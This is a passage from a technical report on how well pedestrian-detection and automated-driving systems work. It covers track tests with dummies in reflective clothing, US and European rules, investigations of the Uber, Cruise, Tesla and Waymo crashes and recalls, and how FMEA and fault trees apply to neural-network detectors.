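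In 2025, AAA repeated the night test with newer versions of the same models. It also dressed the dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that American road workers wear. The table shows in how many of five runs each car avoided the dummy:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
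| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

When the dummy wore ordinary clothes, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 night runs, up from none in 2019. The Camry and the Tesla accounted for nine of the 12, so the 60% average is a poor guide to how any one of the four cars performed.

AAA's measurements for individual runs show how hard it is to trace a collision to the detector. In two of the Malibu's night runs, the brakes came on at almost the same distance from the dummy, 8.8 and 8.9 metres. In one run, braking peaked at 1.03 g and the car stopped with more than a metre to spare. In the other, it peaked at 0.69 g and the car hit the dummy at 35 km/h. The car had responded to the dummy both times, so something went wrong after the first detection. Perhaps the software lost track of the dummy and released the brakes, or the brakes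 built up pressure too slowly.

The Tesla warned the driver in all five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, at 24 to 27 metres, but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because the driver had released the accelerator, which in an electric car makes the motor brake gently, here at 0.2 g. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h. At 0.2 g, a car needs more than 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so in the three runs without a collision the dummy had probably walked out of the car's path in time, by 14 to 22 centimetres. If the driver had ignored the warning, the car might have hit the dummy in all five runs.

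The Accord did not respond at all in two of its five night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, although AAA had kept the conditions as constant as it could. No two runs produce exactly the same images, and if the detector's confidence score for the dummy was close to the threshold, a difference of a few centimetres in the car's position could have determined whether it braked. A fault in the tracking software or the braking rule could produce the same pattern, and the test cannot show which explanation is correct.

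Five runs are also too few to estimate a failure rate. Even in identical conditions, five runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence). If all 20 of the Camry's runs count as one sample, the limit is still 14%. A safety case for a driverless car needs evidence that failures are far rarer than that.

### Reflective strips

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so at night it looks bright to a driver just behind the headlights. Strips on the wrists, knees and ankles make a pedestrian especially easy to notice, because people quickly recognise the pattern of moving points as someone walking. An engineer listing triggering conditions for a missed pedestrian would probably include dark clothing and treat reflective clothing as the easy case.

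Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested this assumption for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

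The Forester stopped in time in 52 of 53 runs. In the other run, with strips and 10 lux, it still slowed by more than 80%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much the other two cars slowed on average before reaching the dummy, with low beams:

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
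| CR-V, no lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, no lighting | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

When the dummy wore the strips, neither car slowed in any run, at any light level or from either side. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for a dummy in black, to an impact speed of about 6 km/h, but hit the same dummy at full speed when it wore the strips. This is the clearest case in the track tests of a repeatable failure under conditions that an engineer can specify and recreate. A developer can add the strips to the test programme and check whether an update fixes the fault.

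Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate segments instead of a whole human form. They concede that the cause is unclear, and the experiment could not determine it because they had no access to the detector's output. Whatever the cause, an engineer cannot infer what a detector will find from what people can see. The effect of lighting was also hard to predict. With more light, the CX-5 slowed more for the dummy in black but not for the dummy in white, and the CR-V slowed less for the dummy in white at 20 lux than at 10. But switching to high beams on the unlit crossing raised the CR-V's slowing for the dummy in black from 0% to 40% and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%.

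The strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. Kidd and Spivey left open whether the brighter material would preserve the human outline. AAA's later test with real work clothes had mixed results. The Malibu and the Tesla did slightly better at night with the high-visibility clothes, and the Camry avoided the dummy regardless. The Accord responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothes but in none of the five with high-visibility ones. That difference alone could be due to chance, since all three responses would fall among the ordinary-clothes runs about one time in 12 if clothing had no effect. But the CR-V, also a Honda, had not slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips in any run, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

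Across all 167 runs, the three cars hit the dummy 59% of the time. This figure is not an estimate of the risk in traffic, because Kidd and Spivey chose the mix of conditions, and a quarter of their combinations with low beams involved strips that few pedestrians wear. They also stopped testing a combination early when a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly came almost to a stop. Estimating the risk requires crash records, and Kidd and Spivey cite an earlier analysis of such records which found that pedestrian emergency braking reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night.

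### Ratings and standard dummies

Before these experiments, IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" and the Forester "superior", the top rating, in its night test. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Organisations worldwide use dummies built to a common specification, so that they look like a person to cameras and radar and results are comparable. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design their algorithms too narrowly around the dummy. Hasan and colleagues found a similar problem in detectors tuned to one benchmark. A dummy on a platform also moves in a straight line at a set speed, whereas a real person may hesitate, turn back or push a bicycle.

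Ratings have become stricter since then. IIHS (2026) now requires a "good" result in the pedestrian test for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+. In March, 45 models qualified, including the Camry and the Forester. The Accord received the lower award, which requires only an "acceptable" pedestrian rating. The 2026 Mazda CX-5 joined the top group in July (IIHS, *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026), and the Tesla Model Y and the Kia Telluride joined in September (IIHS, *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026). The CX-5's award is not evidence that the new model brakes for pedestrians wearing reflective strips, unless IIHS has added such strips to the dummies' clothes.

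Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has tried to make its tests harder to prepare for. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that it wants to reward systems that also work outside idealised test conditions. The 2026 tests therefore add "robustness layers", variations on the standard scenarios. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) groups those for frontal collisions under speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare, with no heading for clothing. In one layer, the adult dummy crosses at 8 km/h, a jogging pace. The glare layer covers a condition that Michaelis and colleagues left out of their image corruptions.

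Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) combines predictions of a car's performance with verification tests, in which a laboratory checks those predictions on the track. This resembles a safety case more closely than a fixed test does, because someone has to state in advance where the system works, and a test can prove the statement wrong. However, the laboratory can check only the kinds of variation in the protocol.

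### The US rule and the driver's responsibility

The United States adopted a binding rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, in May 2024. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, it requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), and most manufacturers must comply by September 2029. The systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that they must intervene for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Stopping from that speed takes about 20 metres even when braking at 1 g, more than three times as far as in the tests at 40 km/h. The car must therefore start braking while the pedestrian is still much smaller in the image, and on an unlit road the headlights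 may barely reach that far.

On 24 November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA says the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms that make cars brake unexpectedly. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 deadline still stands. NHTSA had already postponed adding pedestrian braking to its five-star consumer ratings until the 2027 model year, as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports.

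Until the rule takes effect, the main industry-wide minimum is a voluntary commitment from 2016, which 20 manufacturers have now fulfilled. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), or by 5 mph (8 km/h) in both. The target in both tests is another vehicle, not a pedestrian, and a car that approaches at 25 mph can qualify even if it hits the target at 15 mph (24 km/h).

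Such a low standard is defensible only because a driver remains responsible. AAA describes pedestrian detection as a backup for an engaged driver, not a replacement. A system that prevents 60% of the collisions that would occur when the driver overlooks a pedestrian makes the car safer, but a driverless car that avoided only 60% of the pedestrians in its path would be unusable. The driver's presence also gives engineers reason to choose a confidence threshold that allows more misses than would be acceptable in a driverless car, because the driver may still brake when the system misses someone, while a false alarm creates a new danger.

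Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the proposed delay unnecessary. Perez quotes its complaint that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking, while giving manufacturers more time to make the technology work in ordinary cars. The comparison has some merit, but the test results for ordinary cars do not apply directly to driverless ones. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, have lidar and far more cameras than the three SUVs that Kidd and Spivey tested, so a developer would have to run the reflective-strip test on such a vehicle to know how it responds.

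## Crash investigations, recalls and defect inquiries

A track test records whether a car brakes but seldom shows why it failed to. After a serious crash, investigators can ask the company for the vehicle's data, which may show when the system detected the victim, how it classified the victim and what it planned to do. Two US agencies publish their findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. NHTSA looks for defects that affect whole fleets. It begins with a preliminary evaluation, can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, and can press the manufacturer for a recall. Manufacturers usually carry out recalls of driving software by updating it.

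### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, outside a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the vehicle as a Volvo SUV with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

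The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h and was still more than 100 metres away. The system then followed her until the crash:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
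| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the past positions. Calculating speed takes more than one position, so after each change the system treated the pedestrian as stationary. When the class stayed the same briefly, the system had enough positions to detect movement. But the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane was to follow the lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car instead of crossing in front of it.

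The system assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". It assumed that they were static and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only if it had classed them as pedestrians without interruption, and it never classed this woman as a pedestrian.

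At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's lane, and only emergency braking could avoid a collision. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in such a situation, so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator received no alert when that second began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

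After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking for automated driving.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed, it needed 27 metres to stop. Uber also capped the build-up of braking at 5 m/s³, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that level. The Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. With immediate full braking, the car would therefore have stopped just short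 of her or, allowing for some delay in the brakes, hit her at a far lower speed.

The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, when the system first classified the woman as a "bicycle" from lidar data. If the system had predicted then that she would cross, ordinary firm braking at 4 m/s² would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

A benchmark would count this pedestrian as missed for the whole 5.6 seconds, because no detection of her ever had the right class. In the scheme of Miller and colleagues, she would be a case of confusion with another class. To stop for her, the car needed a record of her movement rather than the right class, but the tracking software erased that record when her assigned class changed. The detector still contributed, since a stable class, even a wrong one, would have preserved her past positions. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it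 now keeps an object's history when the class changes, and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when this can only make the collision less severe.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Every rule described above worked as Uber's engineers had designed it, so the crash fits the definition of a functional insufficiency, with a person walking a bicycle across the road as the triggering condition. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. The next section discusses whether a hazard analysis would have exposed these rules before the crash.

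### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then ran over her and dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned an investigation, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from the resulting reports.

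The taxi began tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. When she stepped onto the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, the taxi correctly predicted that she would leave its lane before it reached the crosswalk, so it kept accelerating, from about 9 to 22 km/h, during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The pedestrian then stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic, while a Nissan approached her.

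At 4.8 seconds before its own impact, the taxi predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them. The software did not check for collisions between other road users, so the prediction did not affect how the taxi drove. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 1.9 seconds later, in full view of the taxi's cameras.

The taxi lost track of her 0.9 seconds after that collision, and from then on it classified and tracked her only intermittently. Someone who has just been struck by a car looks and moves unlike the pedestrians in most training images, which probably explains the loss. She entered the taxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The taxi sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 30 km/h.

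The system braked as a precaution because it had detected something in the space ahead, without needing to recognise a person. This is some evidence for the approach behind occupancy networks, although the braking came too late to prevent the collision.

The front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and the taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. The software classified the collision using the positions it had tracked just before the impact. The taxi's own body hid much of the area close to the bumper from its lidar sensors, and the software wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the vehicle. One twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again to pull over, and dragged the pedestrian about six metres at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi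 stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which put the system into a degraded mode. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that engineers have to account for functional insufficiencies as well as implementation defects. Preventing the dragging did not require better tracking. Cruise staff had described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic", and no developer can collect training images of every way a body can move after an impact. Koopman argues that a vehicle that has lost track of a person it has probably hit should not move until a remote operator approves. Such a rule makes the vehicle safer without improving the detector, and a reviewer can check it line by line. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have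 driven on without checking.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In both crashes described above, the sensors had a usable view of the pedestrian for several seconds. The US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns conditions in which visibility is too poor for the cameras. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in March 2026. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* puts the number of cars covered at 3.2 million, up from 2.4 million when the inquiry opened.

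NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's answers had revealed crashes the agency had not known about, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise that its view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before the collision.

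NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines the alleged defect more narrowly than these misses suggest, as a failure of the "degradation detection system" to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. This system is a runtime monitor, which checks while the car is driving whether the detector's output can be relied on. NHTSA is therefore asking whether drivers learn in time that visibility is too poor for the cameras. A timely warning may be sufficient if a driver is responsible for the car. A driverless car would need the same monitor and a way to respond safely on its own.

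Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. In April 2025, Tesla announced that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or in which cars.

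NHTSA's information request of 2 July 2026 gave Tesla until 12 August to respond. Its questions show what an outside assessor would need to know. NHTSA asks at what distance the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which reduced-visibility conditions it cannot recognise at all. For two versions of the monitor, the agency asks for the threshold, the number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. A monitor, like a detector, has a trade-off between false alarms and misses. If the threshold is low, drivers get frequent warnings on clear days and may stop paying attention to them. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of one such warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

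Elon Musk has said publicly that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If this statement were taken as FSD's operational design domain, Tesla would have to show that FSD detects vehicles in dense fog, and the crashes under investigation would count directly against FSD.

The inquiry was still open in early December 2026, so NHTSA has not yet established whether there is a defect. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes either. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly distance driven with FSD, and Tesla has told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

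### Unexpected braking

A second Tesla inquiry concerned the opposite error. Between 2022 and 2026, NHTSA investigated complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braked for no apparent reason while a driver-assistance function controlled their speed. Drivers call this phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, for 695,000 cars, or roughly one report for every 27 cars. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act.

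Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. These ranges cover everything from gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² (10 mph over three seconds) to braking at 8.9 m/s² (20 mph in one second), which is close to the limit of the tyres. NHTSA's summary does not break the reports down by severity. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which suggests that the software mistook shadows for obstacles, but the agency does not identify the component responsible.

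The absence of collisions is only partly reassuring. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the gap to the cars behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so braking triggered by the same false positive might last longer. NHTSA also states that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists.

Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, which may explain much of the decline. But complaints are an imperfect measure. NHTSA found that they rose around recalls, media coverage and the opening of the inquiry, and owners used to occasional false alarms may no longer report them.

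The two inquiries may be connected. In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the pattern in the braking complaints coincided with this change, and in the visibility inquiry it has asked for Tesla's records on the switch. A higher detection threshold would reduce phantom braking but cause more misses, so NHTSA has also asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to state how each one affected the rate of misses. Without the answers, outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla reduced one error by increasing the other or improved the detector enough to reduce both.

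The difference in harm between the two inquiries, no collisions in one and a death in the other, is weak evidence for a low threshold because the counts come from different kinds of record. A driver feels every false braking and can report it. If FSD fails to detect a vehicle and the driver brakes in time, the driver may never know whether the system would have reacted, and no public count includes the event.

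### Waymo's recalls and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver to compensate for an error, and the company owns the whole fleet, so it can update every vehicle within days. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, which is based on government data, lists six recalls between 2024 and 2026. In one of them, in May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because they could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. Such objects are difficult for a detector. A chain across a driveway is thin, returns few lidar points and is missing from the class lists of most driving benchmarks. A vehicle may therefore hit a chain because the detector missed it, but it could also do so because the planning software treated a detected chain as harmless. A description of the collision alone does not show which of the two happened.

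The recall over school buses has a clearer cause. US traffic law generally requires drivers to remain stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, the taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then set off again too early. Waymo had programmed them to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In some encounters the software calculated that the taxi was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

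That feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a software release in August 2025 that changed how the system predicts the intentions of other road users. This improvement made a previously harmless rule in another component dangerous. For a safety case, this means that test results from one release do not automatically apply to the next, even for unchanged parts of the software.

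Waymo identified the cause in October 2025, validated a correction and installed it in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In December it reported the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, and stated that no collisions had occurred. The school district in Austin, Texas, already had doubts by then. In a letter published by NHTSA, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 per week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of these five may have involved taxis that had not yet received the correction, because installation continued until 17 November.

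This explanation does not cover the later incidents. The NTSB is investigating passes in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the installation was complete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

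The later incidents do not prove that the correction was wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined their probable cause, and some may have causes that the correction was never meant to address. A child getting off the bus is in the same danger whatever the cause. A safety argument therefore has to show that the taxi will wait until the stop arm is back in, whereas a software correction usually addresses one known cause of its failure to do so.

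If incidents occur at random at the rate Austin reported, 1.5 per week, two weeks would pass without one about one time in 20 even if a repair had no effect. So two weeks without an incident are reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen at all. To show with 95% confidence that it has fallen to less than a tenth of its old value, Waymo would need 20 weeks without an incident. School holidays do not count towards these weeks, and a new release in the meantime could change the rate again. The absence of citations is weaker evidence than the absence of incidents. Waymo found the first known case, in September 2025, through its own monitoring, and the taxi had not been cited for it.

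In other cases Waymo has restricted where its taxis drive while it looks for the cause. According to its report to NHTSA on construction zones, the company limited freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Nine days of road experience is too little to show much, so the evidence for this repair presumably came mostly from testing. Narrowing the operational design domain is still a stronger measure than an update alone, because it removes the dangerous situation whether or not the engineers have understood the cause.

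### Where the chain broke

The cases can be sorted by the step at which the system failed, from the sensors to the vehicle's response:

| Case | Where it failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Unstable classes in detection, then tracking, prediction and response | Sensors located the pedestrian 5.6 seconds ahead |
| Cruise, impact | Prediction of the Nissan's collision, then tracking and a late response | Detection of occupied space |
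| Cruise, dragging | Detection and tracking of a person under the car, then response | Camera images showed her legs |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Sensing, then detection or tracking of the vehicle ahead, and the warning | Not clear |
| Tesla, unexpected braking | A false positive in an unidentified component | Drivers could override the braking |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Not clear | Not clear |
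| Waymo, school buses (before the repair) | Prediction and response | The taxis slowed or stopped for the bus |

Outright missed detections are most prominent in the Tesla crashes in poor visibility. In Tempe and in the first Cruise impact, the system had located the pedestrian and could have avoided her with better tracking, prediction or braking rules. A safety case based only on the detector's recall would not have covered most of what went wrong in either crash. Detectors still matter, since the Tempe failure began with the detector repeatedly changing the pedestrian's class. Seven rows are also far too few to estimate how often each step fails.

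The way cases are selected also skews this table. Investigators choose crashes because someone was hurt or because a pattern attracted attention. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then walks clear, or the driver brakes in time, the miss does not appear in an agency's files. Harm also depends on factors other than the detector. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records the opening of an inquiry. Cameras and lidar cannot see through an SUV, so even a perfect detector would have had little time, and much depends on how fast a car should drive past a parked vehicle near a school. Comparing crashes with safe driving requires the distance driven, which is discussed later with the driving statistics.

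A single crash can refute a general claim. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco show that an automated driving system can kill or seriously injure someone without any component reporting a fault. Engineers can also turn them into specific tests, such as a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road or a pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car. Passing these tests shows that the developer has dealt with the known cases, but it is little evidence that the system will handle an unfamiliar one.

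Most of the evidence also comes from the companies under investigation. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of recordings, including a playback of the sensor data, and the table of changing classes depends on this material. Koopman recounts that Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that its taxi had dragged the pedestrian. In the school-bus query, NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders know that most incidents came after the repair, but not how many.

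## Hazard analyses applied to detectors, and where they fall short

The NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor in the Tempe crash. A hazard analysis is meant to find dangers before anyone is hurt. It first identifies dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle, then looks for possible causes in its components.

Neural networks make little difference to a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. If a car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path, the danger is the same whether the cause is a leaking brake line, a loose camera or a detector error, and engineers can rate it without knowing anything about the network. They can also use the analysis to work out, from the car's speed and brakes, how far away the detector has to find a pedestrian and how long it can miss one before the miss becomes dangerous. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception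 Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) takes this vehicle-level analysis as given and looks for causes of the known hazards in the car's perception, which is the step where the difficulties begin.

*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ISO 21448 in which the detection algorithm ignores a person on a skateboard because they move faster than the pedestrians in the training data. A detector that processes single images cannot measure speed, so the example must concern one that combines several images or uses radar. Suppose the people in the training data walk at about 1.4 m/s and the skateboarder rides at 5 m/s. From four metres to the side, a walker reaches the car's path in 2.9 seconds and the skateboarder in 0.8 seconds, so the detector has less time to detect the skateboarder, whom it is also more likely to ignore.

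### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail, and work out the effect of each failure on the vehicle and its possible causes. They usually also rate how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs and how likely existing checks are to catch it. Part of the worksheet for a camera and a pedestrian detector might look like this:

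| Failure mode | Effect | Causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera delivers no image | Car loses its view ahead | Corroded connector, broken cable | Sealed connector |
| Detector omits a pedestrian | Car does not brake | Skateboard, dark coat, glare and an unknown number of others | More training data, with uncertain effect |
| Detector reports a pedestrian who is not there | Car brakes for no reason | Shadow, poster and an unknown number of others | Higher threshold, which causes more misses |

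*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argues that this kind of failure analysis works for learned components without modification. Some of the faults are new, such as a mistake in the training set or in the layout of the network. But these faults can only raise the error rate, so the failure is always a wrong output for some input, as in most other software.

This is right about the first two columns, but the analysis stalls at the third. An engineer can list the causes of a dead connector in perhaps a dozen lines, but the causes of an omitted pedestrian are regions in the space of possible images. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 values between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than 2.2 million digits. Nearly all are noise, and nobody can write a rule that picks out the street scenes, let alone those in which the detector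 fails.

Describing scenes in words reduces the possibilities to a manageable number but leaves things out. Gu and colleagues built a dictionary of synthetic crossing scenes with up to three people on each side of the road. Four groupings on each side and six starting offsets gave them 104 patterns, few enough to test them all. The patterns differ only in who starts where and when. Adding factors such as speed, clothing and light quickly increases the number of tests, since ten factors with five levels each give almost ten million combinations. Even these include the skateboarder only if the analyst thought to make speed a factor.

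### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the dangerous event and branches downwards into its causes. At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough, and at an AND gate all of them have to occur together. The branches end in basic events, and the analyst calculates the probability of the top event from theirs. If the basic events are rare and independent,

*P*(A or B) ≈ *P*(A) + *P*(B) and *P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B).

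For the top event "the car does not brake for a person in its path", three of the basic events might be:

| Basic event | Where its rate comes from |
|---|---|
| Brakes lose pressure | Records of many identical brakes |
| Camera stops delivering images | Endurance tests and field returns |
| Detector omits the person | Depends on the streets, the weather and the people |

The issue in the last row came up at six workshops that Borg, Englund and colleagues held in Sweden with engineers from the car industry, described in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019). One question left open was whether developers may treat a network's misclassifications as hardware failures and apply the target rates of ISO 26262 to them. If they may, an analyst could enter the detector in the fault tree like any other part.

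A miss rate depends on both the detector and its surroundings. Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 people on foot and half of all skateboarders. If one in 10,000 people in the car's path rides a skateboard, the overall miss rate is 0.105%. On a street beside a skate park, where one in 100 rides a skateboard, the same detector misses 0.6% of people, almost six times as many. The chance that a worn brake seal leaks does not change this much from one street to the next.

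The analyst could try to split the event further and join "a skateboarder is in the path" and "the training data contained nobody this fast" with an AND gate. Someone could measure the frequency of the first by counting skateboarders. The second is either true for every car that runs this network or false for all of them, so it is not a random event. An analyst who is unsure which can enter a probability of 0.1 to express that doubt, but the calculation would treat it as if one car in ten had the weakness.

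### Guide words

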